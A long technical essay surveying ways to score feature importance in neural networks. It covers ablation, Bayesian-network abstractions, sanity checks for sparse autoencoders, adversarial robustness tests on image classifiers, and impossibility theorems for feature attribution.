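For a layer of a few hundred neurons, or for the active units of a sparse autoencoder, ablating every unit is practical, so there is little reason to estimate the effects instead. Li found that exact recomputation was still faster than the corrected graph at every number of interventions timed. With tens of thousands of candidates, a sensible plan is to rank them all with a fast approximate score and ablate the top hundred to check whether their high scores are real. Integrated gradients with five or ten steps are a good default for the ranking, and relevance patching is a strong alternative if suitable rules exist for the architecture. Ablating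 a random sample of low-scoring features as well can reveal important features that the ranking missed.

Before testing a classifier for robustness, one usually wants to know each feature's sensitivity as well as its contribution. A feature like *a* in *y* = 4*a* + *b* contributes little on ordinary inputs, so it would rank near the bottom under ablation, but a shift that raised it from 0.1 to 1 would add 3.6 to the output.

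## Scoring features through a Bayesian network

A group at the University of Liverpool scored latent features using a Bayesian network, a small statistical model of which feature values tend to occur together. They altered one feature at a time in the data and measured how much the probabilities changed. Each image needs only one forward pass through the neural network, however many features are scored, and the rest is table lookups, so the method takes very little computation. The drawback is that the original version doesn't measure how altering a feature affects the neural network's output.

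### Building the abstraction

Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) introduced the model, a Bayesian network, in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks*. A Bayesian network is a set of variables with arrows between them. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. In a Bayesian-network abstraction, every variable is a latent feature.

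To build the Bayesian network, an analyst first chooses a few layers of the neural network. One of Berthier and colleagues' examples is a digit classifier with a convolutional layer of 5,408 neurons, a layer of 42 and an output layer of 10. The analyst runs the training images through the neural network, records the neurons' values in each chosen layer before the activation function, and reduces each layer to a few components with principal or independent component analysis. In the example, two components represent the 5,408 neurons.

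A component can take any real value, but a probability table needs a finite list of values, so the next step is to divide each component's range into feature intervals. Berthier and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Uniform intervals all have the same width. Quantile intervals each hold about the same number of training images. The density-based method estimates the density of the training values along the range, then places boundaries where the density crosses a low threshold and at marked dips above that threshold. For uniform and quantile intervals, Berthier and colleagues also add an open-ended interval below the smallest training value and another above the largest, to cover inputs unlike anything in training.

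The choice between uniform and quantile intervals can greatly change the model. Suppose 999 of 1,000 training images have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one has a value of 10. Five uniform intervals, each 2 wide, put 999 images in the first interval and one in the last, leaving three empty. Five quantile intervals hold 200 images each, and four of them lie entirely below 1.

The Bayesian network has an arrow from every feature in one chosen layer to every feature in the next chosen layer, and no other arrows. It is built this way because, in a neural network whose layers form a single chain, each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. This is true of whole layers, but it may not be true of two or three components per layer. Two images can have the same components in layer 2 and differ in everything the components leave out, so the features of layer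 1 may still carry information about layer 3. The Bayesian network also treats the features in its first layer as independent, whereas principal component analysis only makes them uncorrelated.

Fitting the tables is a matter of counting. Take a tiny abstraction with one feature *A* in the first layer and one feature *B* in the second, each with a low and a high interval, and fit it to 100 images. If *A* is low for 70 of them, the table for *A* has 0.7 for low and 0.3 for high. If *B* is low for 63 of those 70 images and high for 27 of the other 30, then *B* has a 0.9 probability of matching *A*. The probability of an image's whole combination of intervals is the product of the relevant table entries:

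$$P(f_1, \dots, f_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(f_i \mid \text{parents of } f_i).$$

An image with both features low therefore has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

The tables grow quickly, because a feature with *p* parents needs $m^{p+1}$ entries when it and its parents are each cut into *m* intervals. With three features per layer, that is 625 entries at five intervals and 10,000 at ten. With ten features per layer and five intervals, it is nearly 49 million, far more than any ordinary training set could fill. This is why the Liverpool experiments keep so few features.

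Every image used for fitting has a probability above zero in the fitted model, so Berthier and colleagues treat an image with probability zero as an outlier, on which the neural network's answer may be unreliable. They also look for distribution shift by refitting the tables to data collected in use and comparing them with the originals. They use the same model to define coverage measures for test sets.

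### Shifting one feature

Alshareef and colleagues used this model to score each feature's importance. Their algorithm takes a fitted abstraction and a sample of training images, and it leaves the tables unchanged. It first computes the probability of each image's combination of intervals, which gives a list of reference probabilities. Then, for one feature, it moves every image's value to a neighbouring interval, choosing at random when there is a neighbour on each side, and computes the probabilities of the new combinations. The distance between the two lists of probabilities is the feature's raw score. The algorithm then restores the original values and repeats the process for the next feature.

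In the example with *A* and *B*, consider an image with both features low. Moving *A* to high gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, down from 0.63. Moving *B* to high gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. In general, moving a feature from value *v* to *v′* changes an image's probability by the factor

$$\frac{P(v' \mid \text{its parents})}{P(v \mid \text{its parents})} \times \prod_{c} \frac{P(c \mid v', \text{other parents of } c)}{P(c \mid v, \text{other parents of } c)},$$

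where *c* runs over the features in the next layer, which keep their original values. For *A*, this is (0.3/0.7) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.05. The formula shows that a feature can score highly in two ways. Its neighbouring intervals may be much rarer or more common than its own, or the next layer's features may fit badly with the new value. Features in the last chosen layer have no arrows leading out, so only the first way is open to them.

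Choosing the neighbour at random adds a little noise. Alshareef later repeated the shifts 10, 20 and 30 times and found consistent correlation distances.

### From distances to weights

Alshareef and colleagues did not settle on one distance. They tried ten, including the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists), the mean squared error, and the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the lists. To turn distances into weights that sum to 1, they used the softmax function:

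$$w_f = \frac{e^{d_f}}{\sum_g e^{d_g}}.$$

The paper's worked example is a digit classifier with three chosen layers, two components per layer and five intervals per component. In the table below, 1a and 1b are the two features of the first chosen layer, and so on. The distances come from the paper, and the weights are calculated using the formula.

| Feature | Correlation distance | Softmax weight | L1 distance | Softmax weight | Mean squared error | Softmax weight |
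|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.142 | 0.141 | 150 | 0.000 | 0.00000088 | 0.167 |
| 1b | 0.448 | 0.192 | 340 | 0.000 | 0.00000232 | 0.167 |
| 2a | 0.332 | 0.171 | 325 | 0.000 | 0.00000198 | 0.167 |
| 2b | 0.395 | 0.182 | 360 | 1.000 | 0.00000224 | 0.167 |
| 3a | 0.170 | 0.145 | 276 | 0.000 | 0.00000129 | 0.167 |
| 3b | 0.318 | 0.169 | 315 | 0.000 | 0.00000192 | 0.167 |

With the correlation distance, the weights look reasonable but rather flat. The distance for 1b is more than three times that for 1a, but its weight is only 1.4 times as large. With the L1 distance, 2b gets almost all the weight. The distance for 1b is only 20 smaller, but softmax turns a difference of 20 into a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. With the mean squared error, the distances are so small that all six weights are the same to six decimal places.

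The problem with softmax is that its weights depend on the scale of the distances. For example, the mean absolute error, another of the ten distances, is the L1 distance divided by the length of the list, about 600,000 here, so it contains the same information about the features. But softmax gives feature 2b all the weight when applied to the L1 distances, and gives each feature about a sixth when applied to the mean absolute errors. Using more images would also change the L1 weights, even if the extra images behaved just like the old ones.

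Alshareef's 2023 thesis replaces softmax with a linear formula, which divides each distance by the sum of all of them:

$$w_f = \frac{d_f}{\sum_g d_g}.$$

This repairs the problem completely, because any constant factor cancels out. (The thesis's worked example still prints the old softmax values. It gives 1b a weight of 0.192 under the correlation distance, whereas the new formula gives 0.248.) Applied to the same distances, and to the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the lists as probability distributions, the linear formula gives these weights:

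| Feature | Correlation | L1 | Mean squared error | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.117 |
| 1b | 0.248 | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.184 |
| 2a | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.190 |
| 2b | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.205 |
| 3a | 0.094 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 0.135 |
| 3b | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.181 | 0.169 |

The weights are now broadly similar across distances, and 1a comes last in all four columns. The top feature still depends on the distance, with 1b ranking first under six of the ten distances and 2b under the other four. Some distances always rank the features identically, which inflates 1b's majority. The Euclidean (L2) distance, the mean squared error, its square root and a fourth measure called anti-fit form one such group, and the L1 distance and the mean absolute error form another. If each group is counted once, 1b and 2b each rank first under three distances.

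The measures disagree more about which feature ranks highest when the abstraction is larger. The thesis reports linear weights for two other classifiers, one for the handwritten digits of MNIST and one for the ten classes of small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, with three features in each of three layers. On MNIST, the top feature is 2b under the L1 distance, 3a under Jensen–Shannon and 1a under correlation. On CIFAR-10, L1 and correlation both favour the third feature of the first layer, but Jensen–Shannon favours 3b. The L1 weights on MNIST range only from 0.099 to 0.117, and equal weights would each be 0.111, so that ranking rests on small differences.

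### Improbable combinations and influential features

The distance measures how much more or less probable the edited combination of intervals is than the original. For an ordinary image, this usually amounts to how odd the new combination is relative to the training data. The score contains no information about how the neural network's output would respond to a shift, because the network runs only once on each image, before the shifts, and the method doesn't feed the shifted value back into it as an ablation would.

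This can be far from importance. Suppose a network sorts images into two equally common classes, and an abstraction of one layer has two independent features, *C* and *D*, with two intervals each. The network's decision depends only on *C*, which is low for one class and high for the other. *D* is low on 95% of images. Moving *C* to its other interval flips every decision, but both intervals have probability 0.5, so no image's probability changes and all ten distances are zero. Moving *D* changes no decisions, but it takes most images from a probability of 0.475 to 0.025. The linear formula therefore gives *D* a weight of 1 and *C* a weight of 0.

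Quantile intervals are designed to produce equal probabilities like those of *C*, so with them a feature in the first layer scores above zero only if the next layer's features depend on it. The added outer intervals have the opposite effect because no training image falls in them, so moving a feature into one gives a probability of zero however the neural network would have reacted.

Many of the distances also give most weight to common images. If an image's combination has a probability of one in a million, a shift that makes it ten times rarer adds less than one millionth to the L1 distance. A tester interested in unusual inputs would want rare images to count most.

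The score is still a sensible measure of how strongly the abstraction would react if something disturbed the feature. This is useful for monitoring a network for distribution shift, and it fits the model's original purpose. But the algorithm does not support interpreting the score as the feature's role in the decision.

### Why shifts in layer 1 leave layer 3 alone

Another experiment in the same paper measures how features affect each other. Alshareef and colleagues again shift one feature in the training sample, but this time they refit all the tables to the altered sample and compute the mean squared error between each old table and its new version.

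In the six-feature example, shifting 1a changed the tables of 2a and 2b by 0.0086 and 0.0081. The largest effect of one feature on another was that of 2b on 3b, at 0.0114. Shifting either feature of layer 1 had no effect on the tables of layer 3, which Alshareef and colleagues called surprising. The explanation in the thesis is that each layer of the original network receives its input only from the layer before.

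That explanation is incomplete, because in the original network a change in layer 1 does reach layer 3 through layer 2. The zeros come from the way the experiment edits the data. The sample is like a spreadsheet with one row per image and one column per feature, and shifting 1a rewrites only the column for 1a. The tables of layer 3 are counts over the columns for layers 2 and 3. Those columns are unchanged, so the refitted tables must be identical. This would happen with any network and any data, even a network in which layer 1 determined everything.

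The non-zero entries need the same caution. Randomly shifting 1a while leaving 2a unchanged disrupts the relationship between the two columns, which changes the table of 2a. The size of that change reflects how strongly the features were associated in the sample, not how far 2a would move if someone changed 1a inside the network.

### Reactions to adversarial images

An abstraction useful for assessing robustness should at least respond to adversarial inputs. Alshareef and colleagues tested this on the thesis's MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, which had validation accuracies of 99.38% and 81.00%, respectively. They chose three layers from each classifier, with three features per layer and five or ten intervals per feature, and fitted every abstraction to 20,000 training images. Across abstractions, they varied how they extracted features and how they divided them into intervals.

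They then took the 10,000 images of each validation set and altered them with six attacks on the neural network:

- the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel one step in the direction that increases the network's error
- projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many such steps, in two versions that limit either the largest change to any pixel or the overall change
- Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small change that gives the wrong answer, in the same two versions
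- DeepFool, which looks for the shortest route across the boundary between two classes.

For each attack, they computed the probabilities of the clean and altered images and measured the distance between the two lists. Unlike the importance score calculation, this experiment runs the network on the altered inputs, so every feature in every layer responds as it really would.

Many abstractions reacted clearly to the attacks. In the main results, the L2 distance, the cosine distance and the anti-fit measure all showed a shift for every attack except Carlini and Wagner's, which sometimes had almost no effect on them. This is plausibly because its altered images stay so close to the originals that most features remain in the same intervals. That cannot be the whole explanation, though, because DeepFool also aims for small changes. The failure matters for anyone who wants to use the abstraction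 as an alarm, because a person would also miss an attack that makes only small changes.

The extraction method made no noticeable difference, but the choice of intervals did. On CIFAR-10, for example, the L2 distance detected the shift when the abstraction had five uniform intervals. The number of possible combinations may partly explain this. Nine features with ten quantile intervals each have a billion combinations, so most probabilities are tiny and so are the differences between them. Uniform intervals group the images into fewer combinations with larger probabilities, so the distance can be larger.

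The experiment also lacks a comparison with harmless alterations, such as random noise of the same strength. Any change to an image that moves some feature into another interval can alter its probability, so a non-zero distance alone does not distinguish an attack from harmless noise. Some of the attacks were also allowed to make large changes. The limit of 10 on the overall change in PGD is enough to alter each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, although an attack need not use all of it.

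Most importantly, the experiment tests the abstraction as a whole, not the weights. It shows that the probabilities change when a real attack shifts many features at once, but it doesn't show whether the attacks exploit the features with high weights.

### Adding the label

The thesis tries to connect features to decisions by adding a variable for the label to the Bayesian network. Alshareef fits this variable's probability table by counting how often each true label occurs with each combination of its parents' intervals. The abstraction can then classify an image by computing its features, finding their intervals, and choosing the most probable label.

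Alshareef tried making the label's parents either only the features of the last chosen layer or all the features. The first option keeps the label's probability table small, but it always gives features in earlier layers an importance of zero. When every feature's value is known, the label depends only on its parents, so shifting an earlier feature cannot change the prediction. In one run, such a shift changed no labels, and the accuracy stayed at 73.9%. Earlier features can get a nonzero score only if the analyst adds a direct arrow from them to the label, a connection that the neural network does not have.

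With the label connected to all features, the new importance score is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the feature moves to a neighbouring interval:

$$W_f = \frac{\text{number of images whose predicted label changes}}{\text{number of images}}.$$

Alshareef then rescales these shares so that they sum to 1. The results below are for the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, with two features per layer and five intervals.

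| Feature | MNIST weight | CIFAR-10 weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| 1b | 0.067 | 0.146 |
| 2a | 0.160 | 0.135 |
| 2b | 0.124 | 0.133 |
| 3a | 0.247 | 0.204 |
| 3b | 0.189 | 0.208 |

If all the features were weighted equally, each would have a weight of 0.167. On MNIST the weights vary widely, with 3a weighted almost four times as heavily as 1b. On CIFAR-10 the weights are closer together, and the two features nearest the output have the largest weights.

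This is an improvement because the score is now based on labels. In the example with *C* and *D*, it would correctly give *C* all the weight. But the labels are still predicted by the abstraction, and the neural network isn't used after the initial forward passes. Features in later layers also keep their old values when a feature in an earlier layer changes.

Some of the changed labels may also come from missing data rather than from any relationship between the features and the classes. Six features with five intervals each have 15,625 combinations, and a shift can easily produce one that no training image had. The formula for the label's probabilities then becomes zero divided by zero, and the prediction depends on how the software handles that.

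### How well the abstraction stands in for the network

The prediction-based weights are reliable only to the extent that the abstraction imitates the network. Alshareef's largest version with the label connected to all features had nine features and four intervals, the most an ordinary processor could handle. It classified 93.08% of the clean MNIST test images correctly, compared with 99.38% for the original network. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 63.02% and 81.04%.

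The weights in the table came from smaller abstractions, with six features. The closest match in the accuracy tests had six features and four intervals, and scored 82.55% on MNIST and 49.16% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 ranking is therefore weak evidence about which features matter to the neural network, because it is based on their effect on an abstraction that gets about half its answers wrong, while the network gets about four fifths right.

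Even equal accuracy would not show that the abstraction behaves like the network. In another experiment, on a smaller MNIST network, an abstraction with five features per layer reached 97.67% accuracy against the network's 97.78%. However, Alshareef fits the label to the true answers rather than the network's answers, so the abstraction isn't trained to reproduce the network's mistakes. Two classifiers with equal accuracy can fail on different images. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies of 63.02% and 81.04% imply only that the abstraction and the network disagree on between 18% and 56% of the test images. Counting how often they agree would be a better test, and fitting the label to the network's outputs would be a better starting point for explaining those outputs.

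Alshareef also compared the two classifiers on adversarial images and concluded that the abstraction is more robust. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the networks and their largest abstractions.

| Classifier | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 99.38 | 92.67 | 91.87 | 89.39 |
| MNIST abstraction | 93.08 | 84.51 | 87.32 | 87.60 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 81.04 | 22.02 | 19.80 | 22.95 |
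| CIFAR-10 abstraction | 63.02 | 30.50 | 39.07 | 40.25 |

On MNIST, the network remains more accurate than the abstraction under all three attacks. The network loses slightly more accuracy on average (about 8 percentage points, against 6.6 for the abstraction), but the attacks have little effect. On CIFAR-10, the abstraction does much better than the network.

The comparison is unfair in one important respect, because Alshareef made the attacks against the original network and then tested the abstraction on the resulting images. These images exploit the original network's particular weaknesses, so a different classifier would probably classify more of them correctly even if it were just as vulnerable to attacks made against it. A fair comparison would require attacking the abstraction directly. Alshareef points out that this is difficult, because the division into intervals leaves no smooth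 gradient for an attacker to follow. But adversarial examples may still exist, and an attacker could search for them with methods that need no gradient.

### Using one score to choose the other

Alshareef uses the prediction-based weights mainly to choose a distance, ranking the features by changed predictions, ranking them again under each distance, and adopting a distance whose ranking matches. Alshareef then uses the distance-based weights in the testing measures, reasoning that those measures also work with the distribution of features. A 2023 paper by Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues also uses the distance-based weights in its weighted coverage measure.

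In the thesis's example, five distances matched: L2, correlation, mean squared error, its square root and anti-fit. Four of the five always produce the same ranking, so they amount to only two separate matches. Citing the match as evidence for the chosen weights would also be circular, because the procedure selected them for matching. If changed predictions are the better guide to importance, it is simpler to use them as the weights.

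The two scores may also disagree. On the MNIST network, feature 3b has the lowest weight of nine features under the correlation distance but ranks third of six by changed predictions. The comparison is rough because the two abstractions differ in size, but it suggests that a feature can be unimportant by one score and important by the other.

A direct test would take little compute for networks of this size. If the features are principal components, an analyst can move a layer's activations along one component by the width of an interval, run the remaining layers, and count how many of the network's predicted labels change. Testing six features on 10,000 images takes 60,000 partial forward passes through a network with fewer than a million trained parameters.

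## Checking a score and the limits of what it explains

Every method described so far produces a ranking of features, even for a network that has learned nothing. An analyst can test a ranking in several ways before relying on it, and most of the tests take little compute. A score that passes them measures something real about the network. However, people often use scores to answer questions about things the scores don't measure, and scores provably can't help with some of those questions.

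### Removing the top features

The simplest check is to remove the highest-ranked features together, record how much the output changes, and do the same with random sets of the same size. If the ranking were no better than random, the top set would change the output more than all of 100 random sets only about 1% of the time. If the top set's effect is near the middle of the random sets' effects, the ranking has failed the check.

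A fair comparison uses random sets of units that are active about as often and as strongly as the top-scoring ones. In the Pythia-70M autoencoder, only 16 of 32,768 units are active at a time, so 100 units drawn uniformly at random include 0.05 active ones on average, and any score that favours active units will beat random selection.

If a score is accurate, removing the features it ranks lowest should do little harm. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the AI company Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model, and the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next word) rose by only 2.9%. Strong activations evidently carry most of what that model needs on typical text. But an average can hide large errors on a few inputs, and the result would be more informative if compared with the loss after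 removing a random 92% of activations.

Alshareef used a weaker test to validate the Bayesian-network weights. Shifting different features changed the abstraction's accuracy by different amounts, which the thesis presents as support for the idea of feature importance. Almost any set of features would pass this test, because their effects are unlikely to all be equal. A real test of the weights would check whether the features with high weights had larger effects.

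### Randomising the parameters

Another check is to replace the network's trained parameters with random numbers and repeat the whole procedure. If the results look the same, they come from the data or the method and not from anything the network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders trained on original and randomised language models. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised them by replacing the parameters in each matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. They sampled 100 units from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each one. To score a description, they marked words in a text and asked the language model to judge from the description whether those words activated the unit.

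For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap between them was wider for the smallest models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. A control that received fresh noise as input for every occurrence of a word scored close to chance.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and a random network preserves this structure. An autoencoder can then find a unit for a single word, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues leave the cause open, but their measurements of how widely each unit's activation was spread over different words fit this explanation. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in randomised models the units tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth.

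A good description score is therefore poor evidence that a unit belongs to a computation the model learned. The units of trained models may still be meaningful. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess games in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

Importance scores need the same check. Units in one autoencoder don't correspond to units in another, so one has to compare summaries of the scores, such as the share of the total effect that comes from the top 1% of units. If this share is the same in the trained and randomised networks, a concentrated ranking isn't evidence of learning.

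### Varying the seed, the baseline and the method

A conclusion about a network should not depend on the random seed used to train an autoencoder. To test this, an analyst trains a second autoencoder with a different seed, matches its units to the first one's by direction, and compares the scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found autoencoders highly sensitive to their seed and training settings. A unit that ranks first in one autoencoder but has no counterpart in the other is weak evidence about the model. Changing the number of units is also a useful test, because a larger autoencoder may split a concept among several units and lower the average score of each.

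Changing the baseline can change whether neurons appear to matter at all, as well as how they rank. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) describes a case in which zero ablation and resampling disagree completely about the same neurons. Both results can be right, because the claim that "these neurons matter" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the baseline.

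The choice of baseline also affects how good an autoencoder looks. A common measure, loss recovered, compares the increase in loss from replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction to the increase from replacing them with zeros. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.3 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros. The autoencoder then recovers 97% of the loss. If the baseline instead replaces the activations with their averages, giving a loss of 5, the same autoencoder recovers only 85%.

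Leo Gao made this criticism of the zero baseline in a reply to Bushnaq (2024) in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Bushnaq had estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model perform as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Those autoencoders are now old, but the measure is still calculated the same way.

Comparing scoring methods is informative only if they are supposed to measure the same thing, such as the effect of the same ablation. If two estimates disagree, the analyst can run the ablation and see which is closer to the measured effect. Agreement between estimates is less conclusive, as Xie and Al-Moubayed's results showed.

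### Planting features

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known ones. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each sample. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the correct number of units and level of sparsity.

When every feature was equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them had units close to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

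The autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well without recovering the features because there were 32 features for every dimension, so many different sets of directions could add up to roughly the same activations. This is a serious problem for importance scores because a feature that the autoencoder missed gets no score, and its effect is hidden in other units or in the reconstruction error. Rare features are the most likely to be missed.

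The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the features harder to recover. But TopK succeeded in the simple version, so the failure depends on the autoencoder's design.

An analyst can also test a score by adding a known feature to the training data, such as a small watermark on every image of one class. The trained classifier may not use the watermark, so the analyst checks by adding it to images of other classes. If the classifier's predictions change but the score ranks every latent feature that encodes the watermark near the bottom, the score has failed.

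### Beating something simpler

A complicated method should also do better than a simple one. Korznikov and colleagues built deliberately weakened autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 units. In one version, the directions that the units write to were set randomly and not trained. In another, the same was done to the encoder directions, which determine when each unit activates. The researchers compared both versions with fully trained autoencoders on several standard tests.

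The probing test in the table measures how well the best single unit detects a concept such as sentiment, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes units to make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without changing its other answers about Paris. The variance figures come from one autoencoder design, and the other two rows come from another.

| Test | Fully trained | Random output directions | Random encoder |
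|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing with one unit | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The probing result is the most damaging because, with tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Finding a unit that detects sentiment is therefore not evidence that the autoencoder learned to represent sentiment. Fully training the autoencoder did clearly improve results on the other two tests.

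Korznikov and colleagues put more emphasis on a third version, which performed almost as well as full training and scored up to 0.78 on editing. Its output directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Even at that limit, a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These units still had plenty of room to learn, so the strictly frozen versions are a better baseline.

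Simple methods have also outperformed complex ones on practical tasks, as supervised concept detectors did in Shi and colleagues' survey. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) points to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being evaluated. Simple activation steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations) worked better there than complex methods. For an importance score, a simple baseline could be the average size of each feature's activation. If this baseline predicts the results of ablations equally well, the more elaborate score isn't worth computing.

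### Duplicates and backups

A score can pass all of these checks and still mislead. As the max(*a*, *b*) example showed, ablation can understate a feature's importance when the feature has a duplicate. Self-repair has the same effect, but the backup becomes more active only after the feature is removed.

Suppose a network's output is *y* = *a* + *b*, where *a* = 0.9 and a later part of the network computes *b* = 1 − *a*. The output is 1, and *a* supplies 0.9 of it. Setting *a* to zero raises *b* from 0.1 to 1, so the output stays at 1 and the ablation score of *a* is 0. The gradient of *y* with respect to *a* is also 0 once the effect through *b* is included. Kevin Wang and colleagues found this kind of compensation in GPT-2 Small in 2022. When they disabled the attention heads that copy the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, other heads took over much of the copying.

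One reply is to hold *b* at 0.1 while removing *a*. The output then falls from 1 to 0.1, so the direct effect of *a* is 0.9. The total effect of zero correctly predicts that the network would keep its answer without *a*, while the direct effect shows where the answer comes from now.

Finding an unknown backup takes more work. The Pythia-70M autoencoder has about 537 million pairs of units, far too many to remove one pair at a time. Only 120 of them are active at any one position, but a backup may stay inactive until the feature it backs up is removed. It is more efficient to remove one feature, record which later features change, and then repeat the removal while holding those features fixed.

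### Features that move together

Correlated features cause trouble even when each score is correct for its own network. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information. Training may then produce two equally accurate networks, one relying mainly on the first feature and the other mainly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this possibility, known as the Rashomon property, to prove that no ranking can have all of the following properties:

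- It is faithful, so it puts the feature that a network relies on more in first place.
- It is stable, so it gives the same order for equally good networks.
- It is complete, so it always decides which of two features ranks higher.

The proof is short. A faithful and complete ranking has to rank the first feature highest for one network and the second feature highest for the other, so it is unstable. The proof is also checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

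How unfairly two correlated features share credit depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted decision trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the features' scores, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one feature gets about 5.3 times the credit of the other. For the lasso, a linear method that can drop a redundant variable, the ratio is infinite.

Because of the theorem, an analyst has to choose which property to give up. Someone investigating a single deployed network can give up stability, because it doesn't matter what a retrained copy would do. If the claim is about all networks trained on the data, the analyst can average the scores over many of them and accept ties. One network's ranking can't support a general conclusion, such as that one variable is more predictive than another.

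### States the network never meets

A resampled baseline gives a feature a realistic value, but that value may never occur together with the other features' values. Suppose that *a* and *b* are always either both 0 or both 10. Replacing *a* with its value from another input can leave *a* at 0 and *b* at 10, and the resulting output may be an artefact of how the network extrapolates.

Defenders of ablation can reply that an intervention must break correlations to separate the effect of *a* from that of *b*. This is a good reply if the question is how the network's components are connected, but it is less convincing for how the network behaves in use, because the states that determine the score will never occur. A robustness test can instead change *a* and *b* together, or change the input and let both features respond. Changing the input is realistic as long as the new input is, but it no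 longer isolates one feature.

After an ablation, an analyst can measure how far the activations in later layers fall outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. If they are far outside it, a large drop in the output does not prove that the network normally depends on the feature.

### What a single number leaves out

If *y* = *ab* and both features equal 1, setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1. The two scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1, and neither score shows that the features work only in combination. Raising *a* increases the output when *b* is positive, does nothing when *b* is zero, and lowers the output when *b* is negative. Averaging absolute effects over a dataset hides this dependence on *b*, because it discards the sign of each effect and how the effects vary between examples.

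Scoring sets of neurons, as Xiong and colleagues do, recovers some of the missing information, and scoring each class or type of input separately restores some of the context. Both methods replace one number with several. Fully describing how *n* features interact could require a number for every subset, so an analyst has to choose which combinations to measure.

### A proof that contributions do not predict changes

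People often use contribution scores to infer what would happen if a feature changed. In one analysis of clinical trials, for example, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences are unreliable in general.

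Their theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves up or down by at most δ while the others stay fixed. The person has two possibilities in mind, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls, and uses only the scores to decide between them. The theorem has four premises:

1. The scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the present output minus the average output over the baseline.
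2. The scores are linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.
3. The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range of interest.
4. The class of possible networks is rich enough to contain networks with either behaviour inside the range and any simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

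Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy the first two premises, and the other two usually hold for neural networks. Let specificity be the probability of accepting "rising" when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when "falling" is true, each for the worst network in the class. The theorem then states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 on both, so in the worst case no rule for reading the scores does better than guessing.

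Two small networks show why. Each has a single feature *h* with a present value of 1, a baseline of 0 and a range of interest from 0.8 to 1.2. The first network computes *F* = *h*, and the second computes *F* = 1.5*h* up to *h* = 0.8 and *F* = 2 − *h* after that. Both output 1 at the present value and 0 at the baseline, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in *h* from its present value raises the first network's output and lowers the second's. Changing either network's output near the baseline can also give the feature any other score without changing the network's behaviour in the range of interest. The linearity premise extends the argument to many features, because each feature in a sum of separate functions behaves like this one.

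Bilodeau and colleagues respond in two ways to the objection that training may not produce such networks. They first consider the simple family *F* = *ax*ⁿ − *x* at *x* = 1, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25 to 50% of cases.

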